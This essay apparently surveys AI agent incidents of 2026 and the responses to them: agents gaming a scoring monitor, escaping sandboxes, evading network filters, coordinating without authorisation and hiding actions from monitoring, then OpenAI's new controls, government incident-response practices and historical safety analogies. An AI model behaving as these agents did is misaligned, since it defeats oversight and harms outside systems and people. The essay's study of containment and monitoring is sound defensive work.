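Once developers can reproduce a failure, they can train against it, and AI agents may speed this up. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten known failures, including sycophancy, deception and reward hacking, in small models. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and received a score, repeating this cycle for up to 48 hours.

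The score covered three to five tests of the same failure. For each test, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the model's original result and a perfect one the method had closed. They combined these shares using a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gaps on three tests scores 40%, whereas an ordinary average would give 57%. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method also improved the model's result on a further test that the agents had never seen. When the agents worked on a single test, the improvement did not carry over. Training a model against one blackmail scenario may therefore improve its behavior in that scenario but do little for its behavior in others.

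The agents also beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had proposed any. The comparison favored the agents, because each researcher had at most eight hours and could not revise an idea after seeing its results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded attempts. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded the cases they detected, but any the monitor missed would have made the methods look better than they were.

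All of this depended on people having already described the ten failures and built tests for them. When a failure is unprecedented, somebody first has to decide what went wrong and what would count as a recurrence, and no benchmark can check that decision. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that agents doing such hard-to-check work may make systematic errors that neither they nor their human supervisors notice, and that developers would then release a model they wrongly believed they had fixed.

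## How do lessons become procedures and training?

A developer can train a model against a known failure in a few days, but the people who know why that training was needed may leave within a year or two. To keep the lesson after they leave, the organisation has to fix the fault, add a test for it, require models to pass that test before release, give someone the authority to stop the work, and teach newcomers about the failure.

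In the invented case of the agent that deleted customers' records, the company fixes the immediate problem by removing the administrator's password from the settings file. The failure can still return if the agent can read another password, or when the company adopts the next model. So an engineer repeats the staged test with a dummy password on each new version of the agent. A manager with a launch date to meet can ignore the test score unless the agent must pass before release.

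A release condition can't stop an agent that is already running, so the engineer on duty also needs the authority to stop it. Two years later, her successor may have the same authority but not recognise what the agent is doing, because he has never heard of the June incident. He may even delete the test, since it slows down every release and nobody remembers why it is there. Teaching him the history prevents this, but it can't replace the other steps. A company that only warned its staff about stray passwords would depend on their vigilance every night.

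### After the sycophantic update

OpenAI fixed GPT-4o within days by reverting to an earlier version. In its second explanation, in May 2025, it promised to change how it approves releases by adding tests for sycophancy, giving more weight to testers who talk to the model, and trying some versions on volunteers first. It also promised to block a launch over problems with a model's personality, even if the only evidence was an impression and the user tests looked good.

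OpenAI did add the test. In the system card for GPT-5 (August 2025), it reported results on conversations designed to draw out sycophancy. GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, where lower is better. In early measurements of real use, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI made all of these measurements itself, but the figures from real use are more convincing because they don't depend on prompts written with the known failure in mind.

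GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o, which had scored nearly three times as high on the sycophancy test. But when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in ChatGPT, so many people complained that OpenAI soon gave paying customers the old model back.

The promise about impressions is harder to check because companies rarely announce the launches they have blocked. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, but by then it had far more evidence than impressions.

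These changes also covered only releases. OpenAI never intended to release the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so no release condition could have stopped the attack. The staff on call on 27 June 2026 had to make a decision about a test that was still running, and OpenAI's 2025 promises included no guidance on how to make it.

### After the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's changes of August 2026 applied directly to ongoing work. The company paused reward training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also expanded its monitoring. Classifiers now inspect a model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the agent's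 actions and available reasoning. This monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

Under a new rule, OpenAI aims to notify the people who receive alerts within 30 minutes after a concern surfaces. It expects them to pause the activity if the alert points to a violation of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 19 July, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets 2 hours and 40 minutes after the alert. A pause one hour after the alert would have come 100 minutes before the agents read them.

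The rule also reverses the burden of proof. On 27 June, it would have required the on-call staff to establish that the alarm was false before letting the run continue, and the alarm was real. But they had already traced the alert to a hacking test, and a tired engineer might well record an alert as false because she can explain it. To prevent that, OpenAI needs a list of behaviours that are serious whatever the explanation, which it was still developing in late August. The list is supposed to include unauthorised coordination between agents, which the responders had found on 27 June.

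OpenAI presented its measures under "Changes made", although some were plans. For example, all four parts of its new protocol for misaligned behaviour follow the words "The protocol will".

| Area | What OpenAI reported doing by late August 2026 | What it was still promising |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Barring high-risk code from direct or indirect internet access | Continuous attacks on its own defences by AI agents |
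| Monitoring | Monitoring the chain of thought in reward training and evaluations of frontier models | The same for all work in which a model has tools |
| Stopping a run | Alerting staff at any hour, with the 30-minute rule | A tool that halts all evaluations of one type, and automatic shutdown if nobody responds |
| Severity triggers | Relying on an existing response plan | Defined behaviours and a set response for each level of severity |
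| Decision rights | Relying on the same plan | Named rights to pause work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart |

The 30-minute rule covers training and evaluations with tools only for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. That limit makes sense if the main worry is a skilled break-in, but weaker models can also bother outsiders. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police.

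In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, posted on 31 August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations that summer and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A pause helps only temporarily unless something else changes before the work resumes. The new scenarios in Anthropic's standard pre-release tests are a more durable change, and would be more durable still if a bad result could block a release. Anthropic's disclosures don't yet show whether its changes worked. The false tip and the visa applications it disclosed in October happened between May and August, too early to test the changes.

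### The escape of 20 September

OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. On 20 September, one of its research models got onto the internet during training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes this to a configuration error that gave the model limited access. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run after the agent bypassed a filter on internet addresses and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

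Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of the repaired environments. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI said that the agents had found unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. It repaired these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. It added that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out harder routes, which agents might find if they worked for days, as the agents in July did.

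One of the flaws, in the widely used data compression tool Brotli, shows how a repair can fail to reach the people who need it. A change to Brotli's source code removed the cause in February, before anyone knew it was a security risk, but the project did not release a new version at the time. More than half a year later, systems using the released version still had the flaw.

On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research published further findings from their pilot review earlier in the year. They had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but according to The Straits Times, the two groups had not verified the patches. The monitoring vulnerability matters for the 30-minute rule because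 staff can't respond to alerts they don't receive.

The repairs may all have fixed the specific flaws they targeted, since the agents used one flaw in the package server in June, a different one in July, and a configuration error in September. OpenAI also responded much better in September, stopping the run before the agent did anything comparable to the July attack. But its containment was still not good enough, because even after weeks of security work, both the model in training and the agents testing the defences found a way out.

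### Making the argument before the run

OpenAI has also proposed that safety cases should precede major training runs. A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases, while the debate about them for frontier AI is only beginning.

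The writer of a safety case starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones and gives evidence for each. For a training run, the main claim might be that the agents will not harm anyone outside the company. That could depend on two smaller claims, that the agents cannot reach the internet and that staff will stop the run if they reach it anyway. On 5 July 2026, responders learned that agents had taken control of the package server, which was supposed to help keep them off the internet. If there had been a written safety case, somebody would have had to revise it before the tests resumed on 7 July, and might have asked whether the agents would look for another way out.

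Such an argument is harder to make before training than before a release, because developers don't yet have a finished model to test, and the model may gain unexpected abilities during training. The argument would have to rely more on containment, and the company would have to revise it at set points during the run.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but in his official 2009 review, the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for about thirty years, and that they had left many hazards unresolved. If OpenAI both writes and approves its own safety cases, it may make the same mistake. Somebody with no stake in starting the run should be able to reject them.

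### Ten practices from three agencies

On 16 October 2026, 87 days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, the first American government list of what developers should do about such incidents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* calls it the first government effort to inform designers and deployers about reducing the risks of AI agents. That claim is probably too strong for incident response in general, because Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, has also published a document on the subject, though it says the document is not a list of best practices.

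The American agencies count an agent's uninstructed actions as a control incident only if the actions are significant and compromise explicit or implicit limits that the operator set to define the task or ensure human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to act. The agencies therefore don't treat the agent as the primary cause when hidden text on a web page tricks it into sending out private data, but they do when it exploits a weakness that somebody left by mistake. The break-ins during Irregular's tests would probably qualify for that reason. A control near miss is an event that only risked becoming a control incident.

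In a control incident, an AI system is the source of the harm, which need not involve hacking, whereas in an ordinary cybersecurity incident a computer system or its information is the target. For example, an agent could cause a control incident by making unauthorised payments. GPT-4o's sycophancy would not count because the model broke no limit that OpenAI had imposed on it.

Companies may still disagree about what counts as "significant". The agencies ask each company to set its own criteria and severity scores, and leave further work on scoring for later. Two developers could therefore record the same event at different severity levels, or one might not record it at all.

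The ten practices fall into five stages. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they draw on NIST's general cybersecurity guidance and its AI centre's experience testing frontier models.

| Stage | What the practices cover | Familiar from cybersecurity | Added for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Technical controls and staff readiness | Give each agent only the access it needs; run drills | State the limits of the task; expect agents to find mistakes in the set-up |
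| Detect | Monitoring and the security of the monitors | Watch machines and networks; set traps that reveal an intruder | Watch agents' reasoning; treat their outputs as possible attacks on the monitors |
| Respond | Evidence and shutdown | Keep tamper-resistant logs; revoke exposed credentials | Keep the model's parameters; pause similar agents |
| Recover | Checking containment before a restart | Rebuild from a clean copy; patch the flaw | Replay the incident against the new controls; avoid reinforcing the behaviour in training |
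| Report | Affected parties, government and the public | Notify victims and the authorities | Share transcripts; explain the agent's unsanctioned actions |

Some of the additions match problems that developers and investigators had that summer. The agencies recommend checking key facts with people and with models from a different family, whereas Wijk and colleagues had relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The advice on recovery during training addresses the habits that agents had already learned in training, which OpenAI's server repair in July did not change.

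The agencies could write so quickly because they had a template to copy. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, traces NIST's guidance on responding to computer incidents back to 1991, with later versions in 2004, 2012 and 2025. The older guidance works best where an agent behaves like an intruder, but it offers little help with retraining a model without teaching it to hide its misbehavior.

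### What the official guidance still lacks

On 2 November 2026, NIST published Internal Report 8621, its account of the workshop in May. More than 400 people took part, according to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). Participants found that ordinary security monitoring may miss changes in a model's behaviour and unauthorised actions by agents. Agents are also harder to contain, because they may have access to many connected services, and cutting off one machine may not stop them. ExecutiveGov reports that participants wanted to contain an agent by withdrawing its permissions and credentials instead.

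A company that runs an agent may lack the records it needs to investigate an incident because they belong to the model's developer, a cloud provider or a reseller. Participants therefore called for contracts that give customers audit rights and require suppliers to report incidents and provide evidence. They also recommended that staff rehearse how to respond to an agent failure. MeriTalk reports that NIST plans to revise its main incident guide, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly a second on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

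Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, argues that the October practices leave the victims dangerously exposed. He co-founded a security company, so he has a commercial interest in the subject. However, the agencies do tell developers to set up channels through which outsiders can report an incident, notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, and share timelines and transcripts with them.

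But he is right about the emphasis, since the agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or test agents. A small website cannot follow any of this advice until a developer contacts it, which took 84 days in the Medicare case. The practices are also voluntary for developers. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. A short guide for these organisations could explain which traces agents leave, which records to keep, and whom to call at each developer.

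In September, Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member board that would investigate major AI and cybersecurity incidents but not regulate anyone. The National Transportation Safety Board cannot regulate airlines either, but one of its investigations helped create a new kind of training.

### How airlines learned to teach teamwork

On 28 December 1978, the crew of United Airlines Flight 173 noticed a problem with the landing gear as they approached Portland, Oregon. The captain kept the aircraft circling for about an hour while the crew worked on the problem and prepared the passengers for a rough landing. The first officer and the flight engineer mentioned the fuel several times, but neither told him firmly enough that they had to land. The aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing 10 of the 189 people on board.

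The Board could hear these remarks on the cockpit recording. It blamed the captain for not monitoring the fuel or responding to his crew's warnings. It also found that the other two crew members had either not understood how serious the shortage was or not managed to convey it. In June 1979 it recommended that airlines teach captains to involve their crews in decisions and teach other crew members to be assertive.

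Later that month, NASA held a workshop in San Francisco for airlines and researchers. NASA's studies of accidents and simulated flights suggested that competent crews often got into trouble because they communicated badly or divided the work poorly. The participants discussed how to train crews to use all the people, information and equipment available to fly safely. This practice became known as cockpit resource management, and later as crew resource management (CRM).

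United began the first comprehensive American course in crew resource management in 1981. Robert Helmreich, Ashleigh Merritt and John Wilhelm describe how the training changed in *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (1999). The early courses borrowed heavily from management training and used games that had nothing to do with flying, and some pilots dismissed them as "charm school". Airlines then based the courses on flight situations, let whole crews practise together in simulators, and extended the training to cabin crew and others. The FAA required it for pilots at the larger airlines from 1998, almost twenty years after the crash.

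There is good evidence that CRM changes what crews do. *Team Training in the Skies* (Eduardo Salas and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 studies and found that the training generally improved attitudes, learning and behaviour. Paul O'Connor and colleagues (2008) combined 16 evaluations in a meta-analysis and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour and a medium one on knowledge. The evidence that it prevents crashes is much weaker, because crashes are rare and airlines were changing many other things at the same time. Helmreich and colleagues also noted that attitudes slipped back over the years, even among pilots who had taken refresher courses.

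The best-known success of crew resource management (CRM) is a single case, the 1989 landing of United Flight 232 at Sioux City, Iowa. An engine failure had destroyed the hydraulic systems that controlled the aircraft, and the crew, helped by an instructor travelling as a passenger, steered with the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The captain, Al Haynes, gave much of the credit to CRM.

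Investigators of Flight 173 could work out what to teach because they knew what the crew had said to one another. AI developers record what their agents do, but they keep no comparable record of the people who supervise them. So a teacher who used the decision of 27 June as an example could not show the reasoning that training should correct.

### What AI safety courses teach

Most AI safety courses and fellowships prepare people for research or policy. BlueDot Impact runs online courses in which small groups discuss readings on AI risks, technical safety and governance. In ARENA, a several-week intensive programming course, participants study the internals of language models, train agents with reinforcement learning and write evaluations. MATS pairs its fellows with experienced researchers for about three months, and Anthropic's fellows spend several months on a research project with the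 company's staff. None of these programmes teaches incident handling as a main subject.

Their graduates can still help with several of the steps from repair to training. Someone who has learned to write evaluations could build the test with the dummy password, and someone who can examine a model's parameters could help with an investigation. But writing a good test over two weeks does little to prepare someone to decide in 30 minutes whether to stop an expensive run.

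Training for that decision is scarce and comes mostly from computer security. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that works with American intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play in which participants make decisions about a fictional AI system in a high-stakes setting. A session that short can reveal gaps, such as nobody knowing whom to call, but it is hardly long enough to build a skill. The presenter of a March 2026 webcast from Black Hills Information Security (2026) told viewers that AI incidents had no concrete definition and disclaimed any expertise in AI. This is typical of the field, whose teachers are still learning the subject. Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response* (2026), an industry framework with detailed playbooks, covers the assessment and training of teams in less than a page.

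Staff cannot rely on experience either, because each person handles too few serious incidents. In an invented example, a developer has six serious agent incidents a year, and twelve people share the on-call work equally. Each person handles one incident every two years on average and has a 59% chance of handling none in a given year. Someone who changes jobs after eighteen months may well never handle one. Pilots face the same problem with engine failures, so they practise them in simulators.

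The cases of 2026 would be good material for such practice. Participants could receive the alert of 27 June with the information responders had that day, mixed in with alerts that led nowhere, and have 30 minutes to decide. Researchers and security staff should train together, because each group had some of the knowledge OpenAI needed, and airlines found that whole crews should train as a team. A developer could measure the effect on behaviour without waiting for a real incident by training a random half of its on-call staff before the first unannounced drill and the rest afterwards. It would have to count how often each group paused harmless runs as well as dangerous ones, because a course that taught people to stop everything would soon lose the researchers' support.

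## When did other dangerous technologies get their rules, and what did waiting cost?

American airlines taught crews teamwork for seventeen years before the FAA required the larger ones to do so. Other industries have gone much longer without binding safety rules, and at least one had rules before any known accident. Steam boilers, early nuclear experiments, recombinant DNA and commercial spaceflight cover most of that range. It is useful to compare what people knew at the start, who bore the risk, how people learned, what led to formal rules, and what harm or benefit came from waiting.

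### Steam boilers

When the shell of a steam boiler ruptures, the hot water inside flashes into steam and can wreck a building. In February 1850, a boiler explosion on Hague Street in Manhattan killed more than 60 workers and bystanders. According to *George Herman Babcock*, a page from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, regulators did not adopt rules based on the society's code until 65 years and thousands of explosions later.

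Engineers knew how to make boilers safer years before Congress effectively required it. In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia studied explosions with federal money, and in 1836 it proposed a law. John Burke's *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966) traces what followed. Congress passed a weak law for steamboats in 1838 and a much stronger one in 1852. Federal inspectors then pressure-tested the boilers of passenger boats and licensed their engineers, and deaths from explosions on those boats fell. Congress left factory boilers to the states, most of which did nothing for decades.

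This contrast suggests that factories mainly lacked a requirement to test their boilers. Their owners could have ordered the pressure test that steamboat inspectors used.

Insurers filled part of the gap. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which opened in 1866, inspected the boilers it covered and had good reason to be careful because it paid for the explosions. But owners could avoid inspection by going without insurance, and those with the worst boilers had the most reason to do so. J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) counts over 2,000 American explosions between 1880 and 1890, or about four a week. Ahern is a contractor and gives no source for the figure, though ASME also writes of thousands of explosions over the century.

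In March 1905, the R.B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shut down its newer boiler for maintenance and went back to an old one, according to the New England Historical Society. The old boiler exploded at 7:50 a.m. on 20 March, according to the City of Brockton's *The Grover Disaster* (2018). The four floors collapsed onto one another, and the wreckage caught fire with workers trapped in it. ASME's *140 Years and Counting* lists 58 dead and 117 injured.

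Investigators blamed a crack hidden from inspectors where two plates of the boiler's shell overlapped, so more inspections of the usual kind might not have saved the factory. Boilermakers already had a stronger joint, in which the plates meet edge to edge under riveted straps, but no rule required anyone to use it or to retire boilers with overlapping plates.

Another shoe factory exploded in Lynn, Massachusetts, in 1906. The state then set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published its rules in 1908. Other states began to write their own, so a boiler could be legal in one state and illegal in the next. ASME responded with a common code, the 1914 edition, published in 1915 as a 114-page book. It required the stronger joint for larger boilers. ASME could not enforce the code, so it became binding only where a state or city adopted it.

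The wait did improve the rules. Nobody could have written those 114 pages in 1850, when engineers knew much less about steel and how cracks grow. But legislators could have required pressure tests and licensed operators then, and added the rest later. The number of lives this would have saved is hard to estimate, because explosions became rarer after the code, but factories were also switching to electric motors and better boiler designs.

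### Criticality experiments at Los Alamos

Factory owners could claim not to understand their boilers, but the physicists at Los Alamos, where the United States built its first atomic bombs, understood the hazard they worked with better than almost anyone else.

A mass of plutonium becomes critical when a nuclear chain reaction in it can sustain itself. If each neutron leads on average to *k* neutrons in the next generation, a neutron source placed in the plutonium will appear stronger by this factor:

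multiplication = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

At k = 0.9 the factor is 10, and at k = 0.99 it is 100. At k = 1 the reaction sustains itself, and slightly above that it can grow faster than anyone can react. Experimenters raise k by surrounding the plutonium with a reflector, a material that sends escaping neutrons back. A careful team adds a little of the reflector at a time, plots the neutron count after each step, and uses the plot to calculate how much more it can safely add.

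*Lessons Learned from Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) reviews four accidents in 1945 and 1946. Two happened in an experiment that dropped a slug of uranium through a ring containing more uranium, making the assembly critical for an instant. The physicists called this "tickling the tail of the dragon". They stood behind a wall of concrete blocks and released the slug with a cord. Twice the burst was larger than planned, though it did no lasting harm. Harry Daghlian and Louis Slotin took part in these experiments, according to a later presentation by Malenfant.

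Other experiments had no wall. On 21 August 1945, Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium sphere by hand, with only a security guard nearby. He dropped a brick onto the assembly and received a fatal dose of radiation. Nine months later, Slotin was lowering a beryllium shell over the same sphere, using a screwdriver to keep the gap open. The screwdriver slipped, and he died nine days later. *Criticality Accidents in USAEC Facilities, 1945-1970* (U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, 1971) lists the same cause for both accidents, "hand stacking reflector".

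A week after the second accident, the physicist Raemer Schreiber, who had been in the room, wrote down what he remembered. A colleague who was going to run such experiments while Slotin was away had asked for a demonstration, and Slotin offered to do one "in about two minutes". Schreiber joked that he would leave if it took two minutes but stay if it took half an hour, then went on with his own work, assuming that Slotin knew how far he could safely go. In his report he argued that Slotin had not been criminally negligent, partly because enough observers were present and had agreed to the procedure by their silence. But Schreiber was one of those observers, and by his own account he had not been paying close attention.

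After Daghlian's accident, the laboratory had made one new rule, that nobody could do a hazardous experiment alone. The rule ensured there would be a witness but still let people work with their hands next to the plutonium. Slotin's demonstration followed the rule, and as a result eight people received too much radiation, compared with two in Daghlian's accident.

Malenfant judges the managers negligent for failing to introduce effective controls after the earlier accidents. He was writing fifty years later and may have judged them more harshly with hindsight. But the managers already knew by May 1946 that almost the same procedure had killed a man.

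After the second accident, the laboratory's deputy director suspended all assembly by hand until there was a building for remote operation. Scientists then ran the experiments from about a quarter of a mile away, according to Atomic Heritage Foundation's *The Dragon Bites Twice*. In April 1952, a computation error at Los Alamos set off about five times as many fissions as Slotin's accident, but nobody was hurt. Distance protects people even from mistakes that nobody has foreseen, such as this one, which a rule about bricks and screwdrivers would not have prevented.

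Working by hand was faster, which mattered while the laboratory was racing to build a bomb. But by the time of Slotin's demonstration, the war had been over for months, so there was little left to gain from delaying rules.

Malenfant does not think rules are enough. He puts the experience and diligence of the operators first, and warns against letting a set of rules "become an end in itself". He also recommends at least two independent safety mechanisms for every experiment, a complete record, and a pause whenever the operators disagree. He thinks an alarm would have made no difference in 1946; Schreiber thought the flash had lasted no more than a few tenths of a second.

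### Recombinant DNA

Biologists who learned to combine DNA from different species, by contrast, did not know whether their work was dangerous. Around 1971, the biochemist Paul Berg joined DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that can cause tumours in rodents, to DNA from a virus that infects bacteria. Invention & Technology's *The DNA Dilemma* describes his plan to copy the hybrid in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a biologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, objected that the altered bacteria might spread tumour genes if they escaped and settled in people, and Berg put the experiment off.

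By 1973 the technique had become much easier. In July 1974, a group led by Berg publicly asked scientists everywhere to hold off on certain experiments, including those that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or the genes of animal viruses. This was remarkably quick, as The Scientist's *Reconsidering Asilomar* points out. In February 1975, about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California to decide how the work could resume.

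They agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to a rough estimate of its danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much American biology, built its guidelines of June 1976 on the same idea. Experiments of little concern needed ordinary good practice, while more worrying ones needed a sealed laboratory, bacteria too weak to survive outside it, or both. The guidelines prohibited some experiments. Scientists on NIH grants could lose their funding if they broke the rules, but private companies did not have to follow them.

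The strictness of the NIH guidelines was controversial from the start. In August 1975, 49 biologists signed a letter complaining that a draft was weaker than what scientists had agreed at Asilomar, and the agency's advisers tightened it. The NIH then relaxed the guidelines over several years "as laboratory experience accumulated and dangers of genetic engineering failed to materialize" (Xconomy, *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”*, 2015).

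A lack of accidents could mean either that the precautions worked or that there was little to guard against, so NIH scientists tested the original fear directly. They put the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into *E. coli* and exposed mice to the bacteria. The mice caught the virus rarely or not at all, and far less readily than from the virus itself. Staging this failure in a sealed laboratory gave the NIH a better reason to loosen the rules than a few years without accidents could. The experiment covered only one virus in one weakened type of bacterium, but the decades of work under lighter rules since then also suggest that the danger was small.

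Retrospective estimates suggest that researchers lost two or three years of work at most, and some of that loss was avoidable. The NIH's 1976 guidelines on recombinant DNA had no clear procedure for changing them, so a proposal to loosen a rule could look like an attempt to break it. If the NIH had set review dates and said what evidence would justify a change, it might have dropped the unnecessary rules sooner.

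Critics have mostly objected to who attended Asilomar and what they discussed. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of people off the agenda. The meeting also didn't settle who should profit, although Stanford University had applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. Alyssa Botelho writes that scholars have long criticised Asilomar as "insular scientific self-regulation". She points instead to Science for the People, a radical movement whose biologists were asking at the time how genetic engineering would affect power and equality. An article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society argues that Asilomar's real legacy was its model of scientists governing themselves, rather than any specific rule.

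The narrow agenda probably helped the participants agree in under four days, but it meant that biologists decided what risk was acceptable for laboratory cleaners and neighbours, who were not there. On the day the NIH issued its guidelines, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was debating a total ban that would have applied to Harvard and MIT. The city then gave the question to a board of ordinary residents, who studied it for months and allowed the research with some extra precautions. This is only one example, but it is some evidence that laypeople can sometimes judge such risks well.

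### The spaceflight learning period

In December 2004, Congress barred the FAA from making most rules to protect people aboard commercial spacecraft, so that the new industry could gain experience first. This was nearly the reverse of what the NIH had done. The legal term for this restriction is now "learning period", and people have proposed copying it for AI.

The provision, in the U.S. Code's *National and Commercial Space Programs* title, still lets the FAA make any rule it needs to protect the public, so it is not a general exemption from safety rules. Some of the rules the FAA has made for that purpose also help those on board. GAO, the audit office of Congress, cites crew training and the ability to put out a cabin fire. Before a flight, the company must tell passengers in writing about the risks and the vehicle's safety record, and must warn them that the government has not certified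 the vehicle as safe. Passengers must consent in writing. They also waive claims against the company, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety* (2025).

There are exceptions even for the safety of those on board. The FAA may restrict a design feature or operating practice that has killed or seriously injured someone on a licensed or permitted commercial flight, or that contributed to an unplanned event with a high risk of serious or fatal injury. In either case it has to describe the event. Congress thus treated a near miss as a sufficient reason for a rule, which California's AI law mostly does not. But the FAA cannot impose these restrictions until something goes wrong, and it is not required to impose them even then.

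So far it has made no rule this way. The only event that qualified was the loss of SpaceShipTwo, a rocket plane that Scaled Composites had built for Virgin Galactic, on a test flight on 31 October 2014. Its tail could fold upwards to slow the descent. The co-pilot, Michael Alsbury, unlocked the tail too early, while the craft was still accelerating. The air forced the tail up and the craft broke apart, killing Alsbury and seriously injuring the pilot.

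The National Transportation Safety Board found that Scaled Composites had not protected the craft against a single human error. It also criticised the FAA, which had waived some of its existing requirements for analysing such errors, so the lack of rules for people on board was only part of the problem. The Board asked the FAA and the industry to build a shared database of lessons from accidents, but did not recommend new regulations. Virgin Galactic added a device to stop a pilot from unlocking the tail too soon.

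That repair was useful for one unusual vehicle, but the broader lesson, that no single mistake should be able to destroy a spacecraft, applies to every company. It is unclear whether the FAA could have made it a rule for all of them, because the exception covers only the features and practices that contributed to the accident.

Congress first set the learning period to end after eight years, in December 2012. It has since moved the date eight times, including five times between September 2023 and December 2024. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* page now gives the end date as 1 January 2028, 23 years after the period began. Passengers will not get new protections on that day, because that is when the FAA may start proposing them. In 2023 the agency expected to need about five years from setting up an advisory committee to publishing a final rule. The committee has existed since April 2023, so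 part of that work may already be done. The FAA has also worked on other rules in the meantime. In November 2026, AVweb's *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* described proposals on when to abort a launch and how to estimate the danger from falling debris.

### Has the industry learned enough?

The commercial operators on the FAA's advisory committee say it is too early for passenger safety rules. The committee wants to wait until flights are routine and frequent, which it says "could take decades". A SpaceX executive argued that early rules could freeze designs and keep out safer technology. Another said the FAA was already overwhelmed by licensing. A bill in the U.S. Congress would have barred any new rule on passenger safety until the agency had met its licensing deadlines for two years. Alliance for Space Development's *Extend the Learning Period and Preserve Informed Consent* asks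 for at least eight more years.

The FAA said in 2023 that it and the industry were ready. The RAND Corporation, a research organisation that assessed the question at Congress's request, recommended letting the period expire. It did not find that the ban on rules had itself helped the industry develop voluntary standards, which was one of the things companies were supposed to do in that time. The FAA suggested that the lack of regulation might be one reason there were so few. RAND also reported that companies may hold back data about mishaps for competitive reasons, which would keep them from learning from one another.

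There have been too few flights to settle the dispute. By May 2025, 36 suborbital launches had carried people and one had failed catastrophically, a rate of 2.8%. The true risk could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1% to 14.5%, and passengers asked to consent cannot get a more precise estimate from the overall record.

Waiting for better statistics would take a very long time. NASA requires the companies that carry its astronauts to the space station to keep the estimated risk of losing a crew below 1 in 270. To show from flights alone, with 95% confidence, that a vehicle meets this limit, a company would need about 800 flights without a disaster:

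(269 ÷ 270)⁸⁰⁷ ≈ 0.05

GAO counted 12 American commercial space operations with people aboard in 2023, across all companies. At that pace, 800 flights would take 67 years.

NASA has companies calculate the risk from their designs instead of waiting for those flights, because there is too little flight experience to measure it. SpaceX has flown NASA's astronauts under this requirement, so at least one company can meet a demanding safety standard without halting its work. As with steamboats and factories, one group of people has protection and another does not, although engineers know the same things about both. The comparison is imperfect, because NASA pays for the extra work and its standard is for orbital capsules rather than short tourist flights. It still suggests that some rules for passengers were possible before 2028.

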